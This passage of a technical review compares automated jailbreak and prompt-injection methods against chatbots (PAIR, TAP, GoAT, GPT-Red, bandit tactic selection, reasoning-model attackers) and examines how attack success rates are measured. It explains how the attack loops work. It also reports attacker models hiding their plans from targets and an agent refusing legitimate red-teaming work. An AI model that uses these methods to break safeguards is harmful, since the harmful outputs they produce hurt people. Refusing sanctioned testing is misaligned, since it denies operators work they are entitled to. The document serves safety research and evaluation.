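| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | none |

In these tests, on models that developers have long since replaced, an attacker with text-only access could do better than the white-box GCG, which jailbroke Vicuna on 56 per cent of requests and Llama-2 on 2 per cent. A PAIR run against Vicuna took 34 seconds on average, cost less than three cents and needed no graphics processor.

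The last column understates how many queries PAIR needed, because it leaves out the requests that never succeeded. If each failure used all 90 queries, the GPT-4 experiment took about 5,800 queries and produced 48 jailbreaks, or roughly 120 queries per jailbreak. The same calculation for Llama-2 gives more than 2,200 queries per jailbreak.

PAIR's prompts also transferred to other models. Of those that worked on GPT-4, 71 per cent worked on Vicuna, 65 per cent on GPT-3.5 and 44 per cent on Gemini Pro, but only 2 per cent worked on Llama-2 and none on Claude 2. Prompts found on Vicuna transferred less often, and worked 27 per cent of the time on GPT-4 and 25 per cent on Gemini Pro. GCG's suffixes from Vicuna worked only 4 per cent of the time on GPT-4 and did no better on Gemini Pro, although they did slightly better than PAIR's prompts on GPT-3.5. Chao and colleagues think that meaningful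 prompts transfer well because they exploit weaknesses shared by models with similar training data.

Being readable also helped the prompts get past simple filters. A perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 56 to 3 per cent, but PAIR's only from 88 to 81. SmoothLLM, a defence that tests several randomly altered copies of each prompt, cut PAIR's to 39 per cent. Both tests used prompts developed against an undefended model. An adaptive attack, which refines its prompts against the defended model, might have done better.

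### What the attacker model contributes

An attacker model can respond to the reason the last attempt failed, which random mutation cannot do. It has also learned a lot from its training text about how people persuade one another. That knowledge seems to matter, since the role-playing version of the system prompt accounted for 82 of PAIR's 88 successes on Vicuna.

Chao and colleagues say that PAIR relies critically on the exchange between the two models, but their experiments only partly support this. The first two queries in a stream are the most productive, even though the first is written without feedback. Leaving out the written assessments lowered the success rate on Vicuna from 93 to 87 per cent, but this difference may be chance, because what appears to be the same standard setup scored 88 per cent in the main test.

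Leaving out the examples in the attacker's instructions had a larger effect, reducing the success rate to 76 per cent. The prompts became more direct and less creative. This suggests that much of the method's success comes from the attacker's first ideas, and that the revisions add to it. A run in which the attacker wrote 90 prompts without seeing any replies would show how much the revisions add.

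Success depended on the attacker model, and a larger attacker was not always better. Against Vicuna-13B, Mixtral succeeded on 88 per cent of the requests, using 10.0 queries per success. Vicuna, a much smaller model, succeeded on 78 per cent against a copy of itself, using 20.0 queries per success. GPT-3.5, listed as the largest of the three, succeeded on only 69 per cent, using 28.6. Chao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's own safety training hindered it, and that an open model is easier to keep to the required format.

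*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) examines the same question with more than 600 attacker-target pairs. Stronger models were both better attackers and harder targets, so success depended on the capability gap between the two. Persuasion and social science skills contributed more to an attacker's strength than scientific and technical knowledge did. If the pattern holds, testing a 2026 target with a 2023 attacker will understate what the same algorithm can do with a newer attacker.

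### Where the loop stalls

The 79 per cent in the example above assumes that the thirty streams are independent, but in practice they are not. In *Tree of Attacks*, Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) examined PAIR's prompts and found that many of the opening ones followed nearly identical strategies. They suspect this is because every stream begins with the same instructions and an empty history.

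The overlap can greatly reduce the benefit of running more streams. Suppose each stream has a 10 per cent chance on half of the requests and no chance on the other half, because the strategies the attacker uses most never work there. The average is still 5 per cent per stream. But thirty streams would succeed on about 96 per cent of the first half and none of the second, or 48 per cent overall, and adding more streams could raise that to at most 50 per cent.

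Mehrotra and colleagues also found that most of the attacker's prompts were off-topic: they no longer asked for the information in the original request. An attacker seeking the lemon-cake recipe might end up asking how bakers choose lemons, which the chatbot would answer, but the query would be wasted. When an off-topic prompt was left in the history, the next one was also off-topic up to half the time, significantly more often than after an on-topic prompt.

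Longer streams give the attacker more chances to change strategy, but they eventually become repetitive. Short streams run independently in parallel may miss solutions that require gradual improvement, as *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) points out. The paper also criticises PAIR for reasoning in a fixed way and for not using a loss, a numerical measure of how close each attempt came.

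### Tree of Attacks with Pruning

The remedy that Mehrotra and colleagues propose is to let one line of attack split into several and to drop the weak ones along the way. Their algorithm, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), uses an evaluator model as well as an attacker. Each round has four steps:

1. Branch: for every prompt kept from the last round, the attacker writes several variations, with that prompt's history in view.
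2. Prune before the query: the evaluator checks whether each variation still asks for the original information. The program deletes those that do not, and the target never sees them.
3. Query and score: the target answers the remaining prompts, and the evaluator rates each answer from 1 to 10. A 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search.
4. Prune after the query: the program keeps the highest-scoring prompts, with their histories, and deletes the rest.

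In the experiments, the attacker wrote 4 variations of each prompt, the program kept at most 10 prompts per round, and the search lasted at most 10 rounds. The search could therefore send the chatbot at most 4 × 10 × 10 = 400 queries. A full round begins with 10 prompts and produces 40 variations. If 25 of them are no longer about the lemon cake, the program discards those, sends the other 15 to the chatbot, and keeps the best 10 for the next round.

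*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026), which uses TAP as the basis for a newer method, describes it as a beam search. A beam search explores a tree one level at a time and keeps a fixed number of candidates at each level. If *S*<sub>t</sub> is the set of prompts kept after round *t*, *V*<sub>t+1</sub> is the set of on-topic variations the attacker writes from them, and *r* is the evaluator's rating, then

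*S*<sub>t+1</sub> = the *W* members of *V*<sub>t+1</sub> with the highest *r*.

This resembles selection in a genetic algorithm with a population of ten, except that each surviving prompt keeps a record of the steps that produced it. There is also no crossover, so separate branches never exchange anything. PAIR is the special case in which each prompt has one successor and the program deletes nothing.

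Mehrotra and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 harmful requests, with Vicuna-13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator. People then also judged the responses, without knowing which method had produced them. The figures in brackets are the average numbers of queries, which here include the requests that failed.

| Target | TAP, judged by GPT-4 | PAIR, judged by GPT-4 | TAP, judged by people | PAIR, judged by people |
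|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 98% (11.8) | 94% (14.7) | 84% | 82% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4% (66.4) | 0% (60.0) | 4% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% (23.1) | 56% (37.7) | 80% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 90% (28.8) | 60% (39.6) | 74% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% (22.5) | 44% (47.1) | 76% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 94% (16.2) | 78% (40.3) | 88% | 62% |
| PaLM 2 | 98% (16.2) | 86% (27.6) | 70% | 62% |
| Gemini Pro | 96% (12.4) | 81% (11.3) | 76% | 62% |
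| Claude 3 Opus | 60% (116.2) | 24% (55.0) | 42% | 22% |

TAP had a higher success rate than PAIR on every target with both automatic and human judges, but the size of its lead is less certain. On GPT-4, the lead was 30 points with the automatic judge and 14 with human judges. On GPT-4 Turbo, it was 40 and 18 points. PAIR's 60 per cent on GPT-4 is also higher than the 48 per cent in its original tests, which used different requests and a different judge. TAP again did better on 123 further requests created after the design was complete, succeeding on 89 per cent with GPT-4, compared with 60 per cent for PAIR.

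TAP could send up to 400 queries per request, while PAIR's limit was evidently 60, since it failed on every Llama-2 request and averaged exactly 60.0 queries. The larger budget matters most on difficult targets. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP more than doubled PAIR's success rate but also sent more than twice as many queries. On the GPT models, TAP sent fewer queries than PAIR.

TAP's prompts did not clearly transfer to other models better than PAIR's. Of the 45 TAP prompts that worked on GPT-4, 31 also worked on GPT-4o, 5 on Claude 3 Opus and none on Llama-2. Of the 30 PAIR prompts that worked on GPT-4, 19 also worked on GPT-4o and 7 on Claude 3 Opus, a higher rate on Claude than TAP's. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that PAIR may succeed only with easier requests, which are more likely to work on any model.

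### What branching and pruning each do

To separate the two ideas, Mehrotra and colleagues removed one at a time and attacked GPT-4 Turbo again.

| Version | Requests jailbroken | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without the off-topic check | 72% | 55.4 |
| Without branching | 48% | 33.1 |

The off-topic check was meant to save queries, and without it the attack needed about two and a half times as many. The success rate also fell by 12 points, even though the check only removes prompts. This is probably because only ten prompts can survive each round. A question about choosing lemons gets a friendly answer, while a direct request for the recipe gets a refusal. If the evaluator rates the friendly answer even slightly higher, the off-topic prompt survives instead of the relevant one. If a round contains enough off-topic prompts, the program can delete every prompt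 still aimed at the recipe.

The result without branching is weaker evidence for branching than it looks, because the test put the unbranched attack at a disadvantage. An unbranched attack sends few queries, so Mehrotra and colleagues ran it 40 times for each request and counted a success if any run succeeded. The average was 33.1 queries per request, so even the failed requests can have used no more than about 64 queries across 40 runs. That is fewer than two per run, although each run could have lasted ten rounds. Most runs must have ended almost at once, probably because the check had deleted their only prompt as off-topic. Branching may therefore help partly by providing spare prompts. A better comparison would use an unbranched version that asked the attacker to try again after an off-topic prompt.

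Another variant replaced the evaluator's ten-point scale with a yes-or-no verdict to test whether the scale was necessary. TAP jailbroke the target on 86 per cent of the requests with an average of 23.4 queries, practically the same result as with the scale, even though it could no longer rank the failed prompts and kept an arbitrary ten of them. An attacker that can read the replies apparently needs a graded score less than a genetic algorithm does.

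An evaluator that gives wrong answers is a more serious problem. When GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4 in this role, TAP's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84 to 4 per cent, because GPT-3.5 kept declaring success too early and ended the search after an average of 4.4 queries. With Llama Guard as evaluator and no off-topic check, the rate was 26 per cent. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* concludes that expensive judges bring limited benefit because the attacker's strength matters more. Both findings can hold if a judge has to be good enough not to stop the search by mistake, but further improvements add little.

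### From trees to graphs

TAP can't combine findings from different branches of its tree. One branch might show that the chatbot will write stories about bakers, and another that it will give quantities in a shopping list, but TAP can use the two together only if both turn up on the same branch.

*Graph of Attacks* (Akbar-Tajari, Pilehvar and Mahmoody, 2025) introduces GoAT, which shows the attacker recent exchanges from neighbouring branches as well as from the one it is extending. In the standard setting, a new prompt can draw on exchanges up to five links away. The branches form a graph because one prompt can descend from several others. This resembles crossover, except that a language model combines the parent prompts according to their meaning. GoAT also gives each candidate a relevance score, instead of TAP's yes-or-no check, and sends only the ten most relevant to the target.

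Using the same attacker model as TAP, GoAT jailbroke Llama-2-7B on 20 per cent of the requests, compared with 4 per cent for TAP. On GPT-4, GoAT succeeded on 94 per cent and TAP on 90 per cent, a difference of two requests out of 50, and GoAT needed more queries on average (34.3 compared with 28.8). The TAP figures for these models are identical to those Mehrotra and colleagues had published, so they evidently come from that earlier experiment and not from a new run under the same conditions.

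GoAT reports conflicting results for Claude 3. Its main comparison lists a 68 per cent success rate with 109.3 queries, and a second table lists 12 per cent with 35.9 queries, apparently for the same attacker. Neither result reliably shows how well GoAT works on that model.

Replacing Vicuna with Mixtral as the attacker raised GoAT's success on Llama-2 from 20 to 62 per cent, a larger gain than switching from a tree to a graph. The better attacker doesn't fully explain GoAT's result, because PAIR also used Mixtral and succeeded on only 4 per cent of requests to Llama-2. The requests and judges differed, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a capable attacker benefits from a search that gives it more information.

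The closest thing to a direct test of sharing is a small tuning experiment by Akbar-Tajari and colleagues, who varied how many steps back in the graph the attacker could see and tried each setting on 20 requests. The attacker succeeded on two requests when it could see two steps back, seven with three steps and six with four. But a longer view also includes more of the attacker's own branch, so the gain may not come from the other branches.

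*Graph of Attacks with Pruning* (2025) describes a separate method with a very similar name that also extends TAP to a graph. On GPT-3.5, it succeeded on 96 per cent of 50 requests with 10.4 queries on average, while TAP succeeded on 78 per cent with 26.3, but the two methods used different attacker models. A version using TAP's attacker model still did significantly better than TAP, which is better evidence that the graph helps. Akbar-Tajari and colleagues object that this method keeps only the top-scoring prompts, so each branch has access to little of what was found in the others.

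### PAIR and TAP on recent models

Evaluators still run both algorithms. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that TAP still succeeded slightly more often than PAIR. On Claude Opus 4.8, 8.52 per cent of TAP's attempts succeeded, compared with 7.66 per cent of PAIR's. On Claude Fable 5, the figures were 5.02 per cent for TAP and 4.70 per cent for an incomplete PAIR run. Both methods did better than fixed templates.

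These rates aren't comparable to the 48 or 90 per cent on GPT-4, because they are percentages of individual attempts, while the older figures are percentages of requests. A rate of 5 per cent per attempt could mean that nearly every request succeeds occasionally, or that a few succeed often and the rest never do.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) shows that an attack's success rate per attempt can differ widely from the share of cases it breaks at least once. It adapts TAP to prompt injection and tests two forms on GPT-5, one that searches for a separate injection for each task and one that searches for a universal injection that works across tasks. They succeeded in 4.5 and 4.7 per cent of attempts, while GCG injections transferred from open models succeeded in less than 1 per cent. But over repeated attempts, the universal form broke 30 per cent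 of the task pairs (a user's task combined with an attacker's) at least once, about twice as many as the task-specific form. The task-specific injections worked more reliably on the pairs they did break.

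## What is gained when the attacker model learns, reasons or plans its own tests?

PAIR and TAP carry no information over from one request to the next. If a story about a baker gets the lemon-cake recipe out of a chatbot, the search for a sponge recipe still starts with an empty history. The attacker model's weights do not change, and a person still chooses the method, the requests and the judge. Researchers have tried four additions: a memory of what worked, training the attacker on its results, a small model that learns which known tactics to try, and an agent that plans the whole test. Attacker models have improved over the same period, so it can be hard to tell how much any one addition contributes.

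### Memory

AutoDAN-Turbo, a 2025 attack with the same lead author as AutoDAN, discovers strategies as it runs and reuses them on later requests, much as a human attacker reuses a trick that works.

So far, outside tests don't show much benefit. *Diagnose Before You Refine* gave AutoDAN-Turbo, PAIR and TAP the same attacker model and counted only the first ten queries per request. On 100 harmful requests to each of five open models, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 59.6 per cent of the time on average, PAIR 58.8 per cent and TAP 72.6 per cent. On three commercial models, the averages were 23.3, 21.0 and 48.0 per cent. Across all 13 combinations of model and request set, AutoDAN-Turbo tied with TAP twice and lost to it in the other 11. When a second evaluator graded how useful the replies were, AutoDAN-Turbo beat TAP in five of the 13.

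The paper promotes a rival to all three methods, but this would not obviously bias its results towards TAP over AutoDAN-Turbo. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* also cites a separate 2025 comparison, by Havaei and colleagues, in which TAP did better.

Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Driven Multi-Agent Optimization for Black-Box Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models*, describe EMJO, which divides the work among an attacker, an analyser and a judge that share a bank of successful prompts and reusable strategy patterns. They report that EMJO raises success rates by up to 11 percentage points over existing black-box attacks and cuts the average number of queries by a factor of up to 7.9. Both figures are best cases, and the analyser may account for some of the gain.

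Storing patterns as well as prompts makes sense, because an update can block an exact prompt but miss close variants, as happened with Yu and colleagues' template.

### Training on a reward

A memory changes what the attacker model reads, while reinforcement learning changes its weights to favour prompts like those that scored well.

If the reward depends only on success, the attacker tends to settle on one trick. Suppose it knows two ways to get the lemon-cake recipe, a story that works 60 per cent of the time and a shopping list that works 50 per cent of the time. If it tells the story with probability *p*, its expected reward is

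0.6*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5 + 0.1*p*,

which is highest when *p* = 1. The attacker does best by telling the story every time, although the list is nearly as good. The process also feeds itself, because an attacker that mostly tells stories has few chances to discover that something else works. Perez and colleagues' question-writing model probably became stuck on the word "invisible" in this way.

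A diversity reward makes repetition costly:

reward = success − *λ* × similarity to recent attacks.

Here *λ* sets how much variety matters. Suppose *λ* = 0.5 and similarity is the share of recent attacks that used the same trick. If all the recent attacks were stories, another story gets an average reward of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, while a shopping list gets 0.5. Training therefore shifts the attacker towards lists until both tricks get 0.3, which happens at 60 per cent stories and 40 per cent lists. The overall success rate falls from 60 to 56 per cent, but the developer learns about both weaknesses. The similarity measure must compare more than wording, because otherwise the attacker can avoid the penalty by reusing the same story with a different baker.

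Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-Generated Rewards and Multi-Step Reinforcement Learning* (2024). *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a later OpenAI paper, groups that work with earlier attempts that prompted attacker models or trained them on narrow goals in few settings.

In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) start from a written safety policy instead of a list of forbidden requests. For the baking chatbot, the attacker would receive the rule "give no recipes" and choose its own requests. They measure coverage of the risks, semantic diversity and fidelity separately, and find that improving one can worsen another. They report success rates of 99.5 per cent on GPT-4o and 96.0 per cent on Claude 3.5, both models from 2024. These rates are hard to compare with those on a fixed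 list, because an attacker that chooses its own requests may choose easy ones.

Training an attacker model takes a lot of computation at first, but each later attack can then take little. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box, Adaptive, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful, Applicable... Attacks Are All You Need to Break LLMs*, present this as a main advantage of their method, Indirect Harm Optimization. Their attacker is a masked diffusion model, which fills in blanks across a text instead of writing from left to right. They train it in repeated rounds to generate prompts whose replies a judge rates as more harmful. They say that the trained attacker works on new requests and unfamiliar targets without further training, and that it does considerably better against layered defences than existing attacks do.

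### Many defenders instead of a diversity reward

GPT-Red is the largest known trained attacker. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. They trained it mainly for prompt injection and less for jailbreaks, but the problem of repetition is the same.

GPT-Red learns through self-play, in which attacker and defender train against each other. The attacker is rewarded for causing a valid failure, and the defender for resisting and finishing its original task. Once the defender has learned to resist a trick, the attacker no longer earns a reward for it and has to find another. In one run, the attacker's success rate repeatedly fell as the defender caught up, then rose again.

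This was not enough to prevent repetition. In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses. If stories work on one baking chatbot and shopping lists work on another, an attacker that always tells stories will keep failing on the second. It does better if it first finds out which chatbot it faces.

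In one test, an attacker model trained against nine fixed defenders, and each attack that succeeded against one was then tried on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to fit them to the target. It is unclear whether training against several defenders works better than a diversity reward, and a developer with only one model to train against may not have that option.

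Wallace and colleagues also had to stop the attacker from earning rewards too easily, so in the jailbreak exercises they rejected any prompt that already contained the forbidden content and only asked for it in another form. Otherwise, the attacker could earn a reward by supplying its own lemon-cake recipe and asking for a translation.

### Choosing among known tactics

People have already collected thousands of jailbreak tactics, so an attacker may not need to invent any. The WildJailbreak dataset contains about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics. According to Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer*, combining one request with two tactics gives more than 8 trillion possible instructions for an attacker model. An earlier system, WildTeaming, combines tactics at random, which produces varied attacks, but it doesn't learn from the ones that succeed.

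Researchers at Capital One replaced the random choice with a contextual bandit, a program that chooses among options based on their features and learns from the results. GPTFuzzer's slot-machine rule scores each template on its own record, which helps little when nearly all combinations are untried. A contextual bandit can estimate how well a new combination will work from its similarity to earlier ones. If fictional framings have worked for several baking requests, it will give a new fictional framing a higher score.

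*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The program draws 500 candidate combinations and represents each request and each tactic by ten numbers that reflect its meaning.
2. A network with only 2,201 weights, in the simplest version, estimates how likely each combination is to succeed.
3. The attacker model turns the chosen combination into a prompt and sends it to the target.
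4. An evaluator judges the reply, and the network trains on the verdict.

The program chooses by Thompson sampling, which draws a random score for each candidate from a range of plausible values. Suppose one combination has an estimated success rate of 30 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and another has 25 per cent, with a standard deviation of 15. If both estimates follow bell curves, the second combination gets the higher draw about 37 per cent of the time. Like GPTFuzzer's rule, this keeps the program testing options for which it has little evidence. A single setting makes it explore more widely or concentrate on what has worked.

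In runs of 10,000 trials against Mistral-7B and two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, Capital One's system more than doubled WildTeaming's success rate. It also succeeded on a wider range of requests. A bandit trained against one model also worked against another without retraining. Each run took 70 to 120 hours of GPU time, or roughly 25 to 43 seconds per trial.

The comparison with other kinds of attack is less convincing. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, the system eventually succeeded on nearly every request, but it had up to 150 attempts at each and had already trained for 10,000 trials. Spread over 100 requests, that training would add 100 queries to each. The figures for PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo came from earlier publications. The successful attacks also fell into categories that the dataset's creators had already described, as one would expect from a system that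 only combines known tactics.

*Diagnose Before You Refine* offers a simpler alternative, with six hand-written strategies and fixed rules for switching between them. Its success rate averaged 84.4 per cent on the five open models, compared with 72.6 per cent for TAP. The written strategies may be especially useful to a weak attacker. When Vicuna-13B replaced Mixtral as the attacker against Qwen2.5-7B, this method's success rate fell from 86 to 78 per cent, while TAP's fell from 76 to 32 per cent. The two methods also use different judges to guide the search, so the strategies may not explain the whole difference.

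### Reasoning models as attackers

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. When it attacks another model, it can use this writing to plan, because the target doesn't see it. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) tested whether such a model needs any search algorithm.

In a 2025 preprint, Hagendorff and colleagues tested four reasoning models as attackers against nine targets, using 70 harmful requests. They gave each attacker a system prompt with instructions and an objective, then left it to talk to a target for ten turns. Three judge models rated every reply from 0 to 5, and only a 5, given for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow, counted as a jailbreak.

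Their headline success rate is 97.14 per cent, or 68 of the 70 requests. A request apparently counted as a success if any attacker got the top score from any target at any point. With 36 pairings and ten turns each, each request could draw up to 360 replies. Results varied widely between individual attackers.

| Attacker | Requests with a top score from at least one target | Average harm score of all replies |
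|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 1.85 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% | 2.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 1.70 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | 0.55 |

To test whether reasoning made the difference, Hagendorff and colleagues gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, and tested it on ten requests. Only 4 of 900 replies got the top score, and the average score was 0.89. They conclude that reasoning is essential for high success rates. But Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model, had a lower average than DeepSeek-V3. It often revealed its tactics to the target, and sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. Reasoning seems to help only if the model can also hide its plan from the target and stay in its role.

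The attacker models also showed little creativity. Most of their persuasive techniques matched those in the system prompt, so they were mainly choosing when and how to use ideas that people had given them.

Newer attackers may learn more from failed attempts than PAIR's did. Wallace and colleagues compared an attacker that made independent attempts with one that could read the results of each attempt and revise. For the same number of queries, the one that revised succeeded more often, and the gap widened as the number of queries grew. The attacker was an internal OpenAI model trying to make a GPT-5-series model break its operator's instructions. Its tool could return token probabilities and judges' feedback as well as the reply, so an attacker with text-only access might gain less from revising.

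### Capability of attacker and target

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* also gives a formula relating success to the capability gap. The study ran PAIR, TAP and two other attacks on 50 requests, with up to 25 attempts at each, using 22 open models as attackers and 29 open and commercial models as targets. For each attacker-target pair, it kept the success rate of the best attack. It measured capability by score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects.

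An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its exam score, with a rank correlation of at least 0.84. For a given target, success followed an S-shaped curve that depended on the capability gap:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)).

The logit stretches out differences near 0 and 100 per cent, where a few points mean more. The median line across most targets is

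logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

If both models score 60 per cent on the exam, this gives a success rate of about 31 per cent. If the target scores 80 per cent instead, the rate falls to about 8 per cent. If the attacker scores 80 per cent and the target 60 per cent, it rises to about 71 per cent. A new open model can therefore make an unchanged chatbot easier to attack.

The curve for the Qwen2.5 family also gave good predictions for commercial reasoning models that were not used to fit it. But four early Llama models were much harder to break than expected from their exam scores, probably because of unusually strict safety training. Targets also differed widely in Hagendorff and colleagues' results, where Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring reply to 3 per cent of the requests across all four attackers and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 71 per cent.

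A model's exam score may also be a poor predictor of how well it attacks once it has been trained to jailbreak. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since updated, describes trained "investigator" models with only a billion parameters that jailbroke much larger ones. The study of capability gaps acknowledges that such training could break the pattern it found, but notes that attackers trained on one target often do poorly on newer ones. Limbach and colleagues claim that their trained attacker does transfer, and the two claims need to be tested on the same targets.

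### When the attacker refuses

The most capable model isn't always available as an attacker, because safety training can make it refuse to write attacks. The study of capability gaps had to remove this training from its attackers before comparing them. It did so by fine-tuning them on about 1,500 harmful examples, which requires access to the weights. OpenAI can use an internal model trained only to be helpful that outsiders can't access.

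An attacker model can also refuse after the jailbreak has succeeded. Hagendorff and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 sometimes recognised that it had succeeded, cited ethical concerns and stopped. By then, the target had already given the harmful reply.

### Agents that plan a whole test

Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe an agent built by their security company, Dreadnode. The operator states a goal in ordinary language, such as finding out whether a chatbot will reveal recipes. The agent chooses from more than 45 attacks, 450 ways of transforming a prompt and 130 scoring methods. It then runs the test, sorts the findings by severity and writes a report. The operator can reply with something like "try a different attack", and the agent adjusts the plan.

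The target in their case study was Llama Scout, a mid-size open model that Meta released in April 2025. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports that one operator used the agent to run 674 attacks covering 68 goals in about three hours, with a success rate of 85 per cent. Two of the three attack types succeeded every time. Prompts that assigned the model a persona always worked, and prompts that used an encoding worked 75 per cent of the time.

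This is good evidence of speed, but weak evidence of how well the agent plans. The agent used existing attack methods such as TAP, and a fixed script running the same attacks might have done just as well on this target. Three attack types, five transformations and 68 goals would give 1,020 combinations, so the agent apparently ran only some of them, and the rates for different techniques may have been measured on different goals. The same Kimi model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, acted as both attacker and judge.

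Dheekonda and colleagues say that the agent reduces weeks of work to hours, though they did not formally compare it with expert operators. They acknowledge that a comprehensive test would take closer to days. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the agent sometimes refuses legitimate work because its underlying model classifies the operator's goal as harmful. He chose Kimi because more strictly trained models refuse to plan tests on sensitive subjects such as self-harm.

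Wallace and colleagues provide a better test of what training adds to an agent that plans. They gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5, the model it was trained from, the same tools and ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent. Each attacker could decide which task to try next and apply what it had learned from earlier ones. Over three runs, the two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks. GPT-Red's advantage must therefore come from its additional training. The test is OpenAI's own and covers only prompt injection, so the gain for jailbreaks could be smaller.

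## What does an attack success rate measure?

An attack success rate is a fraction that depends on which requests researchers try, how many attempts they allow and which replies they count as successes. An attack that scores 65 per cent may be better than one that scores 40 per cent, or its researchers may only have made more generous choices. Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to medical trials, where a 65 per cent survival rate at two years can't show that one treatment is better than another with a 40 per cent rate at three years, however many patients took part.

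They argue that comparing two success rates is meaningful if the rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and measure those quantities validly. Many published comparisons of jailbreaks fail at least one of these conditions. A single working jailbreak still proves that a weakness exists, but it doesn't show how common the weakness is.

### What the rate is an estimate of

Chouldechova and colleagues define the quantity through a threat model with three parts:

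- The success criteria determine whether a reply to a given request is undesirable.
- The goal distribution describes which requests attackers make, and how often.
- The conditions cover the attacker's access, resources and other limits.

For the lemon-cake chatbot, the criteria might require a list of quantities and a method. The distribution might be all the recipe requests that users send in a month, and the conditions might allow 20 queries with text-only access. These choices, together with a rule for counting successes, determine the true probability of success, α.

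The success rate measured in an experiment is only an estimate of α, because researchers use a judge in place of the criteria and a list of perhaps 100 requests in place of the distribution. A longer list reduces the error due to chance, but not the error from a biased judge or from requests that don't represent the distribution.

### How the counting rule changes the result

Suppose an attacker tries two prompts on each of ten recipe requests. The first prompt works on four of them and the second on three others. The attacker could correctly report a success rate of 35 per cent (7 of 20 attempts), 40 per cent (the better prompt's 4 of 10 requests) or 70 per cent (the 7 of 10 requests on which at least one prompt worked). More specific labels can also be ambiguous. In *GPTFUZZER*, "Top-1" means the success rate of the best template, while a later study by Chu and colleagues uses it for the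 share of requests on which at least one attempt worked.

An attack success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts allowed. If each attempt has an independent 3 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − 0.97<sup>*K*</sup>. That is 26 per cent for ten attempts and about 94 per cent for 90, which is PAIR's standard query budget.

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison in a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who tested GCG against their own method, Generation Exploitation, on Llama-2-13B-Chat. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model samples tokens. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89 per cent for Generation Exploitation and 31 per cent for GCG. But Generation Exploitation got 392 replies to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, from which a scoring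 model picked the most promising, while GCG got one reply to its final prompt. A request that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested whether the settings themselves mattered by collecting 49 replies to each of the same 100 requests under every setting, using the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. The success rate per reply stayed at around 20 per cent, except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature.

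The two measures can diverge because temperature changes how the successes are spread across requests. Suppose that at a low temperature the baking chatbot always answers two of ten recipe requests and never answers the other eight. Its success rate per reply is 20 per cent, and repeating the requests doesn't help. If at a higher temperature it answers every request 20 per cent of the time, the rate per reply is the same, but 49 tries at each request will almost certainly get all ten answered at least once. The real shift was less extreme. Many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

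Plain repetition can therefore look like a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from the study by Chu and colleagues and sent each one, unaltered, to Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 times at a high temperature. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In the original study, which also allowed about 50 attempts, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88 per cent on this model, and most of the others scored below 60. The two experiments used different judges, so the gap between 83 and 88 means little. But a new attack that gets many attempts should at least beat repetition with the same number of attempts.

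### Requests that a model has no reason to refuse

Many of the 160 requests are innocuous, such as one for an explanation of how adult websites charge for subscriptions. In the original study, a single unaltered attempt succeeded on 31 per cent of the 160 with Llama-2-7B-Chat and on 52 per cent with Vicuna-7B. The innocuous requests probably helped plain repetition reach 83 per cent.

Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in the study's political category against the OpenAI policy the study cited. They found that answering one request would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Several only asked whether the model could do something the policy forbids. Yet the study reported a success rate of more than 80 per cent in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented it as a failure to enforce the policy.

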